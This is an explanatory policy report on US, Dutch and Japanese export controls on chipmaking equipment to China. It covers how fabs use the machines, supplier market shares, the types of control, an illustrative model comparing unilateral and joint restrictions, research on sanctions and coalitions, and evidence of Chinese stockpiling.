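# Staged and comprehensive semiconductor export controls, and how allies are brought in

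## Chipmaking equipment, its suppliers and the rules that restrict it

Semiconductor export controls require firms to get their government's permission before selling chips, or the means of making them, to certain foreign buyers. Since 2019 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have used such rules to keep the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The restrictions came in rounds, each covering what was politically feasible at the time, an approach called staged controls. Comprehensive controls would instead cover all the important items, buyers, services and supplier countries at once. A partial restriction gives buyers time to stock up and rival suppliers a chance to gain customers, while a long negotiation over comprehensive controls leaves the machines on sale until it ends.

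Most of the dispute concerns chipmaking equipment, the machines that manufacture chips, which many sources call semiconductor manufacturing equipment or SME.

### How a factory makes a chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, a deposition machine coats the wafer with a thin film. Another machine spreads a light-sensitive chemical, the photoresist, over the film, and a lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate to project the circuit pattern onto the resist. An etching machine cuts the pattern into the film underneath, cleaning tools strip off the leftover resist, and a polishing tool flattens the surface for the next layer. Inspection machines check for defects and misaligned layers along the way. An advanced chip takes hundreds of these steps. According to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*,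 an explainer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), equipment makes up 70 to 80 per cent of the $10–20 billion that a new fab costs.

Engineers sort manufacturing processes by technology node, a label in nanometres (nm). The number no longer matches a physical length on the chip, but a 7 nm process still packs transistors more densely than a 16 nm one, and its chips do more computing for the same electricity. AI developers need a great deal of computing, so they want chips from the newest nodes. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, judged chips at 16 nm and below the most useful for advanced AI. American regulators set the same threshold a year later.

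Lithography is the main limit on which nodes a fab can reach, because long-wavelength light prints fine lines badly. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 248 or 193 nm light. The best of them, immersion DUV machines, pass the 193 nm light through water, which sharpens the image. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5 nm light and cost up to nearly $400 million each.

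A fab without EUV can still print fine patterns by multi-patterning, which splits each one into several coarser patterns and prints them one after another. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) finds that immersion machines can reach the 7 nm node, but that below it the costs and the share of faulty chips become hard to sustain. Each extra exposure also needs its own deposition and etching, so a fab that relies on DUV needs more of those machines too. The dispute over AI chips therefore concerns immersion DUV and etching tools as well as EUV. IAPS expects China to make only 1 to 2 per cent as many AI chips as American companies in 2026, and attributes the gap to the equipment controls. Some of the gap would exist anyway, because Chinese fabs were behind before the controls began.

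### Who makes the machines

Companies from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan dominate the chipmaking equipment business. *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, by the analysis firm TechInsights, puts worldwide sales at $136.2 billion for that year. The Dutch company ASML led with $27.5 billion, and the rest of the top five were Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan. China was the largest customer, buying $49.3 billion of equipment in 2025 according to the trade association SEMI. That is more than a third of the world total, which is why suppliers are reluctant to give up the Chinese market.

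The totals don't show how specialised each country is. Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calculated national shares for 2024 from suppliers' self-reported revenue. 24/7 Wall St.'s *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026) gives a 2025 figure for KLA in inspection, and the investor research firm Envalith gives one for Tokyo Electron's machines that apply and develop photoresist.

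| Equipment | What it does | Leading suppliers' share of the world market |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints the circuit pattern | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% (2024) |
| Resist coating and developing | Prepares the wafer for lithography and develops the image | Tokyo Electron of Japan 91% (2025) |
| Deposition | Adds thin films | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% (2024) |
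| Dry etching | Cuts the pattern into the film | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% (2024) |
| Polishing | Flattens the wafer | United States 60% (2024) |
| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and misaligned layers | KLA of the United States 74% (2025) |

Together the three countries hold 96 per cent of the market for lithography equipment, 87 per cent for deposition and at least 88 per cent for dry etching. No single country has comparable shares in all three. American firms also dominate some niches more than the table suggests. They have 86 per cent of the market for physical vapour deposition, one way of laying down metal films. CSET cautions that market share is a lagging measure. The data also do not show where each machine was delivered, so they do not identify who supplies Chinese fabs.

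American firms such as Nvidia design the leading AI chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of them using American software and machines, which gives Washington legal authority over the chips wherever they are made. If the Commerce Department refuses a licence, a Chinese buyer cannot get an equivalent from a Dutch or Japanese firm. The nearest substitute is a chip designed by a Chinese firm and made in a Chinese fab, and that fab needs chipmaking equipment.

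If the United States refuses to sell chipmaking equipment to China, Chinese fabs may buy it elsewhere. A fab that cannot buy an American etching machine can ask Tokyo Electron for one, and American firms have little lithography equipment to withhold. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a 2023 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American machines on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. This estimate is a judgement, and Dutch and Japanese firms would first have had to spend heavily on developing rival products. American officials had the same worry, and one told Reuters after the October 2022 rules that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

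### What the controls are for

The stated purpose of the US controls is military. In the preamble to its rules of 7 October 2022, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the system, argued that China uses advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for jamming and radar, and to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited the use of AI to track and surveil citizens. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian industry to the defence sector, makes it hard to tell civilian orders from military ones, which the Bureau gave as a reason for restricting whole classes of fab. American officials have also stated a wider aim. In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said of China's position in AI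 and chips, "No way are we going to let them catch up." The two aims call for different controls, because a government protecting a lead in computing has to block many civilian sales that a government concerned only with military uses could allow.

### The kinds of control

All the American rules work through licences. The Bureau decides which sales need one, and then how it will treat the applications.

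A countrywide control restricts sales of an item to every buyer in a country. In October 2022 the Bureau added entry 3B090 to its control list, covering eleven types of machine useful only for advanced chips. Since then a seller has needed a licence to ship one to China, whoever the customer is.

An entity-based control restricts sales only to named companies or factories. The American version is the Entity List. In December 2022 the Bureau added Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main lithography company, cutting its access to American parts. A listed firm can get around the control by buying through an unlisted one. IAPS reports that Huawei has obtained immersion DUV machines through a large network of affiliates.

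An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the machine. In 2022, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC made 14 nm chips at some fabs and 28 nm and older chips at others. CSIS explains that under the October 2022 rules, an American firm could keep selling general-purpose equipment to the 28 nm fabs without a licence, but needed one to sell the same equipment to the 14 nm fabs. The seller therefore has to know what each fab produces, and American officials can inspect a fab only with permission from the Chinese authorities.

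Under a presumption of denial, the Bureau normally refuses licence applications, so the licence requirement is a ban in practice. In 2022 it applied this policy to Chinese-owned fabs making advanced chips. It reviewed applications for fabs in China owned by companies from trusted countries case by case, and soon gave South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers one-year authorisations to keep buying equipment for their Chinese plants.

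The de minimis threshold is the share of controlled American content above which a foreign-made product falls under American export rules. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis U.S. content*, it is normally 25 per cent for goods going to China and 10 per cent for embargoed countries such as Iran. The maker of a $10 million European machine can therefore ship it to China without American permission if it contains $2 million of controlled American parts, but not if it contains $3 million. The Bureau has since cut the threshold to zero for some chipmaking machines, with exemptions for certain countries.

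The foreign direct product rule covers products based on how they were made, regardless of what they contain. The United States claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from them, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. For example, if a Taiwanese factory uses American machines to make processors for Phytium, a Chinese designer on the Entity List, it needs an American licence to deliver them, even though no American company is party to the sale. In December 2024 the Bureau extended this approach to chipmaking machines, with an exemption for shipments from Japan that was still in force in October 2026, according to a guide by the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026).

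Services controls restrict what people do, even where the goods are outside American jurisdiction. An American engineer needs a licence to maintain a wholly foreign machine in an advanced Chinese fab. Servicing matters because these machines need spare parts, software updates and specialist technicians for as long as they run.

Most American allies have fewer of these instruments because they built their systems around multilateral agreements. The relevant one is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 42 states use to coordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 1996 it succeeded CoCom, the Cold War embargo committee. Members can add an item to the common list only by consensus, and Russia, a member, has blocked updates since 2022, as Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* recounts. Even in good conditions an addition can take up to three years. The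 founding document also bars members from directing the arrangement against any state or group of states, so it could hardly have been used for controls aimed at China. Members may still impose controls beyond the list on their own authority, as the Netherlands and Japan did for chipmaking equipment in 2023.

### Four ways a control can be broad or narrow

A package of controls is seldom purely staged or purely comprehensive. It can cover many items but few buyers, or restrict goods tightly and the technicians who maintain them loosely, and it may bind firms from one supplier country or several. The October 2022 rules were uneven in this way.

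The controls were selective about items. The Bureau listed high-performance chips and computers containing them, but only the eleven types of equipment, all machines for which China had no foreign substitute. That left out immersion lithography machines, which ASML and Nikon sell. Machines that serve both old and new nodes also stayed off the list, and a seller needed a licence for them only when the customer was an advanced fab. The Bureau expected the equipment entry to produce fifty more licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the chip entries. A year later it widened both lists. Nvidia had kept selling Chinese customers slightly slower chips, which the Bureau considered nearly as good for training AI models.

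They reached further on buyers. The Bureau did not try to name every advanced fab. It set thresholds, and any fab in China above them needed licensed equipment:

- logic chips (processors) at 16 or 14 nm and below, with transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon;
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at 18 nm or less;
- NAND, the flash memory that stores data, with 128 layers or more.

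Sellers of some categories of equipment also needed a licence if they could not tell what a fab was capable of. The Bureau also tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including supercomputing centres and AI companies, by extending American jurisdiction to foreign-made goods destined for them. Chinese companies could still buy general-purpose machines for older production lines, such as 28 nm. The risk is that these machines can often be used on more advanced lines too.

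American law already required a licence for support work that contributed to weapons of mass destruction. In the October rules, the Bureau informed American citizens and companies that helping an advanced Chinese fab could count as such work, which CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* calls a novel judgement. This restriction took effect on 12 October, five days after the equipment controls, and bound only Americans. A Dutch engineer working for a Dutch company could still service machines in those fabs, as long as the parts and software were not American.

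The controls were narrowest in the number of supplier countries taking part. The United States acted alone, partly to get ahead of Chinese firms that were already buying in anticipation. The Commerce Department had "briefed and consulted" close allies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), but no ally announced matching rules that day. The Dutch government had been refusing licences for EUV machines since 2019, but the Dutch and Japanese governments still allowed sales of most other equipment made in their countries. The Bureau wrote into the rules that it would replace its unilateral controls if a multilateral regime adopted controls on the same items, which was unlikely given Wassenaar's consensus rule.

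Allies could not have copied the whole American package even if they had wanted to. A CSIS comparison of legal powers in early 2025 found that no ally had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The European Union had no list of restricted buyers and had to rely on sanctions law, while Japan's list covered only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Allies could, however, put individual machines on a national control list. An allied government that agreed with Washington about which machines were dangerous could therefore match American controls on those machines fairly quickly, but could still lack the legal means to match the restrictions on buyers or services.

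## Acting now or waiting for a broader agreement

American officials tried for months to win over the Dutch and Japanese governments before they imposed export controls alone in October 2022. They could have kept negotiating, with every firm still selling, until all the suppliers agreed to stop together. Both approaches may lead to the same rules, but they differ in how many machines reach Chinese fabs in the meantime, and possibly in whether the allies ever agree.

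### The case for each course

An immediate restriction blocks some purchases that buyers would otherwise make during negotiations. Chinese chip companies were already stocking up in 2022, so each further month of talks would have put more machines in their fabs. Acting first also gives negotiators specific controls to discuss. Within weeks of the October 2022 rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would propose the same controls to other supplier countries, according to CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*. A government can also expand its controls later, as the Bureau did the following year.

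The diplomatic argument is that the leading country should accept losses before asking its allies to do the same. Washington could hardly ask ASML to give up Chinese customers while Applied Materials was still serving them. Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau, called the unilateral step "a down payment" that showed the United States had "skin in the game", in remarks quoted in Benson's *Bargaining Chips*. Lam Research expected to lose about $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023, and Applied Materials expected to lose between $250 million and $550 million in a single quarter. Benson doubts that these losses did much to reassure allies. They proved that Washington was serious, but they also showed Dutch and Japanese executives what joining would cost them.

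The main argument for waiting is that a joint restriction keeps competitors from taking the sales that American firms give up. Dutch and Japanese firms had little reason to challenge American companies in equipment that Americans dominate, because they could expect only a small and unprofitable share. If American firms have to leave China, a newcomer can sell there without facing its strongest rivals and use the revenue to compete with them elsewhere. CSIS describes the worst case as one in which American firms lose sales, foreign competitors grow stronger and China's military technology advances almost as fast as before. Benson reports that some companies thought at the time that the controls could stop working within eighteen months if allies stayed out, though these companies stood to lose sales and so had a reason to be pessimistic.

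In the 1990s China launched Project 909 to develop its own chip industry. The trade specialist William Reinsch recalls in CSIS's account that Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold China sensitive equipment while American regulators were still discussing whether to license American sales. In effect, the United States had restricted only its own firms.

A partial restriction also warns the buyer. In a 2023 interview with The Wire China, Gregory Allen of CSIS said he could see the logic of selling China nearly everything, since the profits pay for American research, and the logic of selling it almost nothing. But a government that keeps announcing its intention to hold China back, while leaving it the tools to replace American suppliers, gets "the worst of all possible worlds", he said. Allen added that Commerce officials might reply that there was little point in refusing licences for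 American machines while foreign firms could sell equivalents. The department may therefore have been waiting for the Dutch and Japanese deal before it pressed harder. Waiting does not avoid the warning altogether, though, because a negotiation among three governments and their largest equipment makers seldom stays secret for long.

A single comprehensive set of controls requires governments to use political capital only once. With staged controls, Washington has to make a new request of allies in each round, and allied ministers have to defend each new restriction at home. Benson argues that persuading allies to accept the October controls would use up leverage that Washington might want for later ones, and questions whether this was the right time to use it.

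### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show which quantities matter. Suppose China buys 100 machines a year, 40 from American firms and 60 from allied firms. Once all the supplier countries restrict sales, China receives no more machines.

If the United States acts now, its sales of 40 machines a year stop. Allied firms pick up half of those sales, so they sell 60 + 20 = 80 machines a year until their governments join. If the United States waits, no country restricts sales until all of them agree. Buyers expect the restriction and meanwhile raise their purchases by half, from 100 to 150 machines a year.

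Acting now therefore lets through fewer machines in total if the allies join within 150 ÷ 80 = 1.875 times the waiting period. If negotiating first would have produced a joint control in 12 months, acting now lets through fewer machines as long as the allies join within 22.5 months.

The general condition is

T(staged) ÷ T(waiting) < r(A + B) ÷ (sB + kA)

where A and B are the yearly American and allied sales, k is the share of American sales that allied firms take over, and T is the time until the allies join under each course. The factor r is the rush while everyone waits (1.5 here). The factor s is any rush to buy from allied firms after the United States has acted alone, and in the first calculation s = 1, meaning no rush.

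That last assumption favors staging, because buyers who have just lost their American suppliers will probably expect to lose the others. If they also raise their usual purchases from allied firms by half, they receive 20 more machines a year, for a total of 110 instead of 90, and the limit falls to about 16 months. Changing other assumptions would move the limit further.

| Invented assumptions | Machines a year, acting now | Machines a year, waiting | Allies must join within (waiting period 12 months) |
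|---|---|---|---|
| First calculation | 80 | 150 | 22.5 months |
| Allied firms take over none of the American sales | 60 | 150 | 30 months |
| Allied firms take over all of them | 100 | 150 | 18 months |
| Half taken over, and buyers rush to allied firms | 110 | 150 | 16.4 months |
| All taken over, and buyers rush to allied firms | 130 | 150 | 13.8 months |
| Half taken over, and no rush under either course | 80 | 100 | 15 months |
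| Half taken over, and a rush only if the United States acts now | 110 | 100 | 10.9 months |

Most of the advantage of acting now comes from avoiding the rush to buy that waiting would set off. In the last row, the talks stay secret and the unilateral step causes the rush. Staging is then better only if it brings the allies in sooner than patient talks would. Reports of hurried Chinese buying before October 2022 make that scenario unlikely for chipmaking equipment.

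The actual negotiations were quick compared with these limits. Commerce Secretary Raimondo expected an agreement within nine months, and the three governments reached an understanding in late January 2023, less than four months after the American rules. But the example counts the time until allied rules take effect, because an understanding alone doesn't stop shipments. Nobody knows how long the talks would have taken if Washington had waited.

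The example's worst fault is that it treats every machine as equal. A fab needs a complete set of tools, and one missing type can hold up all the others. Applying the formula to one type of machine at a time is therefore more useful. If only American firms sell a machine and nobody can copy it soon, B and k are both zero. Acting now then stops every sale, and waiting has no advantage unless acting alone damages the wider negotiation. If only allied firms sell it, A is zero and an American restriction on American firms stops no sales. The October 2022 rules roughly followed this logic for the eleven types of machine they controlled countrywide. However, k may be close to zero in the month of the restriction and much higher two years later, once an allied firm has developed a rival product.

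### If the allies never join

Without an allied agreement, staged controls let through 80 machines a year indefinitely. Whether that is bad depends on what waiting would have achieved.

Suppose no approach would have persuaded the allies. A government that waited would eventually give up, and if it then imposed no controls, Chinese purchases would return to 100 machines a year. Staged controls would keep out 20 of those machines, because American firms would lose 40 sales a year and allied firms would gain 20. If allied firms eventually took over all 40 sales, the controls would keep out no machines, and American firms would still have lost the business.

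The staged course does much worse if the allies refuse because the United States went first, for example because they resent the fait accompli or because their firms have grown used to the extra sales. Patient talks would have let in 150 machines and then none. Under the unilateral restriction, the total passes 150 after 22.5 months and reaches 400 after five years.

A government doesn't know in advance which of these situations it is in, so it has to compare probabilities. Suppose that after a unilateral start there is an even chance that the allies join at 18 months, and that otherwise they never do. Over five years, 120 machines arrive if they join and 400 if they don't, an average of 260. Suppose also that a government that waits either gets its agreement at 12 months, after 150 machines have arrived, or gives up then and restricts only its own firms, in which case 470 arrive over the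 five years. In this example, waiting leads to fewer machines on average only if it raises the chance of an agreement from 50 per cent to above about 66 per cent.

### Gradual or immediate pressure

Scholars of economic sanctions have argued for decades over whether to apply heavy pressure at once or increase it step by step. Their research applies only partly to chip controls. Most sanctions are meant to hurt a country until its government changes a policy, while chip controls are mainly meant to deny China a capability, which they can do even if Beijing never concedes.

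The best-known advice is to "slam the hammer", meaning to impose sanctions quickly and at full strength. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 cases between 1914 and 2000 and judged that sanctions had contributed to at least partial success in about a third. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average, compared with 8.4 for failures, and cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of its national income, about double the figure for failures. The researchers argue that, with time, a target finds other suppliers, makes new alliances and rallies opinion at home, while rival exporters, or the sender's own firms, undercut the restriction.

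These averages support the advice less firmly than the slogan suggests. An episode's length doesn't show how fast the sender imposed the sanctions, since a government can impose a complete embargo in a day and keep it for decades without success. Hufbauer and colleagues also accept that causation runs both ways, because senders dislike admitting failure and so keep unsuccessful sanctions in place longer. Other scholars, including Dashti-Gibson, Davis and Radcliff, objected to the measure of success, which multiplies a score for the outcome by a score for how much the sanctions contributed. On the outcome score alone, 54 per cent of the cases count as successes. Hufbauer and colleagues responded by also analysing the two scores separately. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) used an earlier version of the study as its best example of inconclusive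 evidence, since both sides of the argument cite it.

The category closest to chip controls is attempts to weaken a rival's armed forces. The comparison is awkward because the category includes the two World Wars, and the sender also used covert or military measures in 78 per cent of the successes. Successful sanctions of this type lasted more than six years on average. For a control that denies a capability, long duration can even be the aim. If China still lacks EUV machines fifteen years after the Netherlands first refused to license them, the controls will have worked. The point about adjustment applies even more strongly to chip controls, because equipment that arrives between rounds can go on making chips for years.

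Later advice mostly favours speed. CNAS (2019), an American security think tank, concluded from academic work that senders should aim for major, immediate damage, which leaves target governments less room to adjust. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, reviewed cases from Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and concluded that gradual escalation and weak enforcement let targets adapt instead of complying. Nephew's *The Art of Sanctions* instead recommends increasing the pain methodically where the target is vulnerable and leaving other areas alone. The Bureau's approach was closer to this, since it began with machines that China could not get elsewhere. The Atlantic Council (2020) warned American officials not to scorn incremental steps.

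Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their advice to act quickly and decisively. Doing so in pursuit of an ambitious security goal usually requires several countries, and bringing them in takes time, if they join at all. Pressing reluctant allies can weaken the result, because the talks drag on or the partners water down the measure to reach agreement. A government can therefore follow the advice only if its allies are already on board. The United States did not have that option in October 2022 because its allies had not agreed to join.

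*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a game-theoretic model of export controls by Yoon and colleagues, in which very strict rules speed up the rival's own innovation and very lenient ones allow persistent evasion. The best controls in the model combine carefully targeted enforcement with compliance costs that firms can bear. The model is a useful correction to the worked example, which leaves out Chinese innovation. A joint ban on all equipment might keep out the most machines, but it might also guarantee Chinese toolmakers their whole home market. The paper describes a trade-off between strict and lenient rules, but a government choosing when to act also faces the problem that a strict American rule can send Chinese buyers to allied suppliers before it leads to more Chinese innovation.

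### Getting allies in and keeping them

Estevez's "down payment" has some academic support. Martin (1992) argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that coalitions often form because the leading country uses persuasion, threats and promises on partners that would otherwise let it do the work. Partners respond only if they believe the leader will follow through. An expensive measure makes that more believable, because a government that has publicly hurt its own exporters would look foolish if it backed down. In *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, Martin (1993) tested this on 99 cases since 1945 and found that costly measures coincided with high cooperation. The finding is a correlation, and leaders may accept high costs in the cases that already worry their allies.

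Hufbauer and colleagues are sceptical of such signals, because protests from injured companies at home can drown them out. Their own figures are mixed. In cases aimed at military power, successful senders had higher average costs than unsuccessful ones (2.9 against 2.4 on a four-point scale), but across all cases their costs were slightly lower.

Chip controls raise another problem for Martin's argument. Allied firms can pick up part of what American firms lose, so the sacrifice that proves American resolve also gives allies more reason to stay out. In the example, half of what American firms give up goes to allied companies. And while the sacrifice can convince the Dutch government that Washington will not back down, it can't show that advanced Chinese chips are as dangerous as Washington thinks. Benson contrasts the chip talks with the sanctions on Russia after 2022, when the allies already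 agreed on the threat.

A coalition can also be worse than none. Early statistical work found that sanctions with more international support did no better than unilateral ones. Using an earlier edition of the same case collection, Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, tested whether coalitions fail because they form over the hardest disputes, or because partners who agree on a shared principle can no longer compromise, and found little evidence for either. The pattern fitted a third explanation, backsliding, in which governments sign up and later drop out. More cooperation went with fewer concessions from the target when no international organisation backed the sanctions, and with more concessions when one did, although on one of the two measures the improvement just missed the usual test of significance. Only ten of the 110 episodes had a high level of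 cooperation, so the results depend heavily on a few cases.

The grain embargo of 1980 shows how each defection from an agreement can make restraint more expensive for the countries that remain. Eight days after President Carter restricted sales to the Soviet Union over its invasion of Afghanistan, the other main exporters promised not to exploit the embargo. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price, and Argentina dropped out. Australia and Canada then began to sell more too. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year, and President Reagan ended the embargo three months after taking office.

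Drezner argues that an international organisation prevents such backsliding by reassuring members about each other, compensating waverers and giving ministers an answer to their own lobbies. The chip coalition has no such body, because Russia can block the Wassenaar Arrangement, so Drezner would expect it to be fragile. It may be sturdier than a grain cartel, because few countries make advanced equipment and ASML cannot ship a large, expensive EUV machine as quietly as a trader might ship wheat. Governments could still loosen their controls less visibly. CSIS notes that the Dutch government might never publish a change in how it reviews licence applications, for example from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. Its allies might then not notice if it changed back. Drezner also measures success by how much the target concedes, whereas even a leaky coalition can keep important machines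 out of China.

The surprising result about unilateral sanctions has not held up well either. *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan, 2009) used a newer collection of cases and found that multilateral sanctions worked more often. This removes one reason to avoid coalitions, but it leaves open whether a government should act before it has one.

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, offers a theory of the standards a group sets for admission and the order and speed with which it admits countries. They argue for starting with a small number of states that want deep cooperation and admitting others later. If everyone joins at the start, reluctant members pull the common rule down towards what they will accept. A committed core can first set a demanding rule that later members have to meet.

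This seems to support staging, and Washington's decision to begin with two allies instead of all 42 Wassenaar members. But it assumes that the founders can achieve something worthwhile without the others. The Netherlands matters to an equipment control even if it is reluctant, because its firms make lithography machines, while an enthusiastic government whose firms make none adds almost nothing. Outsiders can also undermine the control by selling the machines that members withhold, whereas outsiders to an environmental treaty might only enjoy its benefits for free. The first group therefore has to include the suppliers that can undo the control, whether or not they are the most willing. The theory works better for the next group of countries. After the January 2023 understanding, CSIS urged the three governments to bring in Germany, which makes key components for the machines, and South Korea,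 which has a small but sophisticated equipment industry.

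## Stockpiling before restrictions take effect

The worked example assumed that Chinese fabs buy 50 per cent more machines while they wait for a ban. Sales records suggest that this assumption was reasonable. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, uses figures from the five largest toolmakers to put China's spending with them at $38 billion in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. Part of that increase was anticipatory buying, meaning early purchases by customers who expected restrictions. Part of it would have happened without any controls, and the two are hard to tell apart.

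### How a coming rule brings purchases forward

Buyers can start preparing before any government has drafted a rule. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that in 2019 YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time on replacing American equipment, although no significant American control applied to the company yet. After October 2022, buyers had little need to rely on rumours of new restrictions, because Washington had said it would update its controls every year. A fab that expects a ban next year can immediately order the machines it had planned to buy over the next three years.

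The negotiations give buyers more time to stockpile, because the machines stay on sale while the talks continue. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), Gregory Allen of CSIS explains that American agencies have to agree with one another, with American toolmakers and with governments such as those of Japan and the Netherlands. He puts the time between updates at a full year.

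Publication removes the remaining doubt about what a rule covers, and buyers often have time to stockpile before it takes effect. The December 2024 rules restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip, but the restriction took effect a month later. Jordan Schneider predicted that planes full of it would fly to China over the holidays. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis replied that manufacturers had to do something with existing stock that few other customers wanted.

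Once a rule is in force, buyers turn to whatever it leaves out. In September 2023 the Dutch government began requiring licences for ASML's newer immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and above. Chinese orders for the two best models fell to zero in 2024, while orders for the older NXT:1980i, which can also make 7 nm chips, nearly tripled. Buyers could guess that the next round of controls would cover the NXT:1980i too, and in September 2024 it did. The Dutch government could still approve individual sales, as Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* recounts.

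Buyers can bring forward only a limited number of purchases. ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026* explains that no supplier can raise output quickly because each machine contains tens of thousands of parts. A rush of orders therefore mostly changes who gets the machines. Money is a weaker constraint in China than elsewhere. The latest round of the state chip fund put in at least $48 billion, and CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, earned a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

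Installation limits stockpiling more tightly. A lithography machine needs clean-room space, specialist engineers and the rest of a production line around it. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and of ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition machines, told investors that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" their purchases. CSIS takes this as confirmation that many machines were still uninstalled. Spare parts are also hard to stockpile, because a fab has to guess which ones will fail and some deteriorate in storage. Fabs can't buy software updates before they are released.

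### What China bought

Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment had been growing long before the rush. Tech and Business' *Senate Bill Would Ban US Exports of DUV Chipmaking Equipment to China*, citing NBC News, gives $10.7 billion for 2016 and about $51.1 billion for 2025. The article describes these as imports of DUV machines, but the 2025 figure far exceeds ASML's worldwide machine sales that year, so it must cover all kinds of chipmaking equipment. It is also close to the $49.3 billion that SEMI reports for Chinese equipment purchases.

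China's share of ASML's system sales (sales of machines) fell from 41 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* gives system sales of €21.8 billion in 2024 and €24.5 billion in 2025, so system sales to China fell from about €8.9 billion to €8.1 billion while the company's overall system sales grew by 12 per cent. Total sales, which also include servicing and upgrades, were €28.3 billion in 2024 and €32.7 billion in 2025. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) lists 36 per cent for 2024 and 33 per cent for 2025, which understates the fall because the 2024 figure is a share of total sales and the 2025 figure is a share of system sales.

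China's share is larger by number of machines than by sales value, because ASML does not sell its most expensive products, the EUV machines, there. The House committee calculated that Chinese buyers took 59 per cent of ASML's lithography machines in 2024. That would be about 247 of the 418 sold, and roughly 90 of those 247 were immersion machines.

In the table below, the 2022 value share comes from the Hindustan Times (2026), the 2023 share from Caixin Global, which calls it revenue, and the later ones from Tom's Hardware. The shares by number for 2022 to 2024 come from the House Select Committee on the CCP. The last immersion figure is an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank.

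| Year | China's share of ASML's system sales, by value | Share of all ASML lithography machines, by number | Share of ASML's immersion machines, by number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 15% | 29% | 26% |
| 2023 | 29% | 44% | 45% |
| 2024 | 41% | 59% | 70% |
| 2025 | 33% | – | about 68% |
| 2026, first half | 19%, then 14% | – | – |

Quarterly figures show the timing better. ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* (2025) gives the share of system sales for the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, and The Edge Singapore gives it for April–June 2025. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 comes from TrendForce, and those for 2026 come from Tom's Hardware. The two 2023 figures come from Caixin Global and appear to use the same measure. The Japanese date comes from TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*.

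| Quarter | China's share of ASML's system sales | Controls at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | 8% | Late January: understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan |
| July–September 2023 | 46% | July: Japanese controls start. September: Dutch licensing of newer immersion machines starts |
| July–September 2024 | 47% | September: Dutch licensing extends to the NXT:1980i |
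| April–June 2025 | 27% | December 2024 American rules already in force |
| July–September 2025 | 42% | No change in the Dutch treatment of the NXT:1980i |
| October–December 2025 | 36% | As above |
| January–March 2026 | 19% | As above |
| April–June 2026 | 14% | April: members of Congress introduce the MATCH Act |

The first two peaks fall in quarters when Dutch licensing rules were about to start, as anticipatory buying would produce. The 2025 peak fits less well because it came a year after the last Dutch deadline. Sales also didn't rise when the MATCH Act appeared, but months pass between an order and a delivery, so a rush that began in April 2026 would not show up by June.

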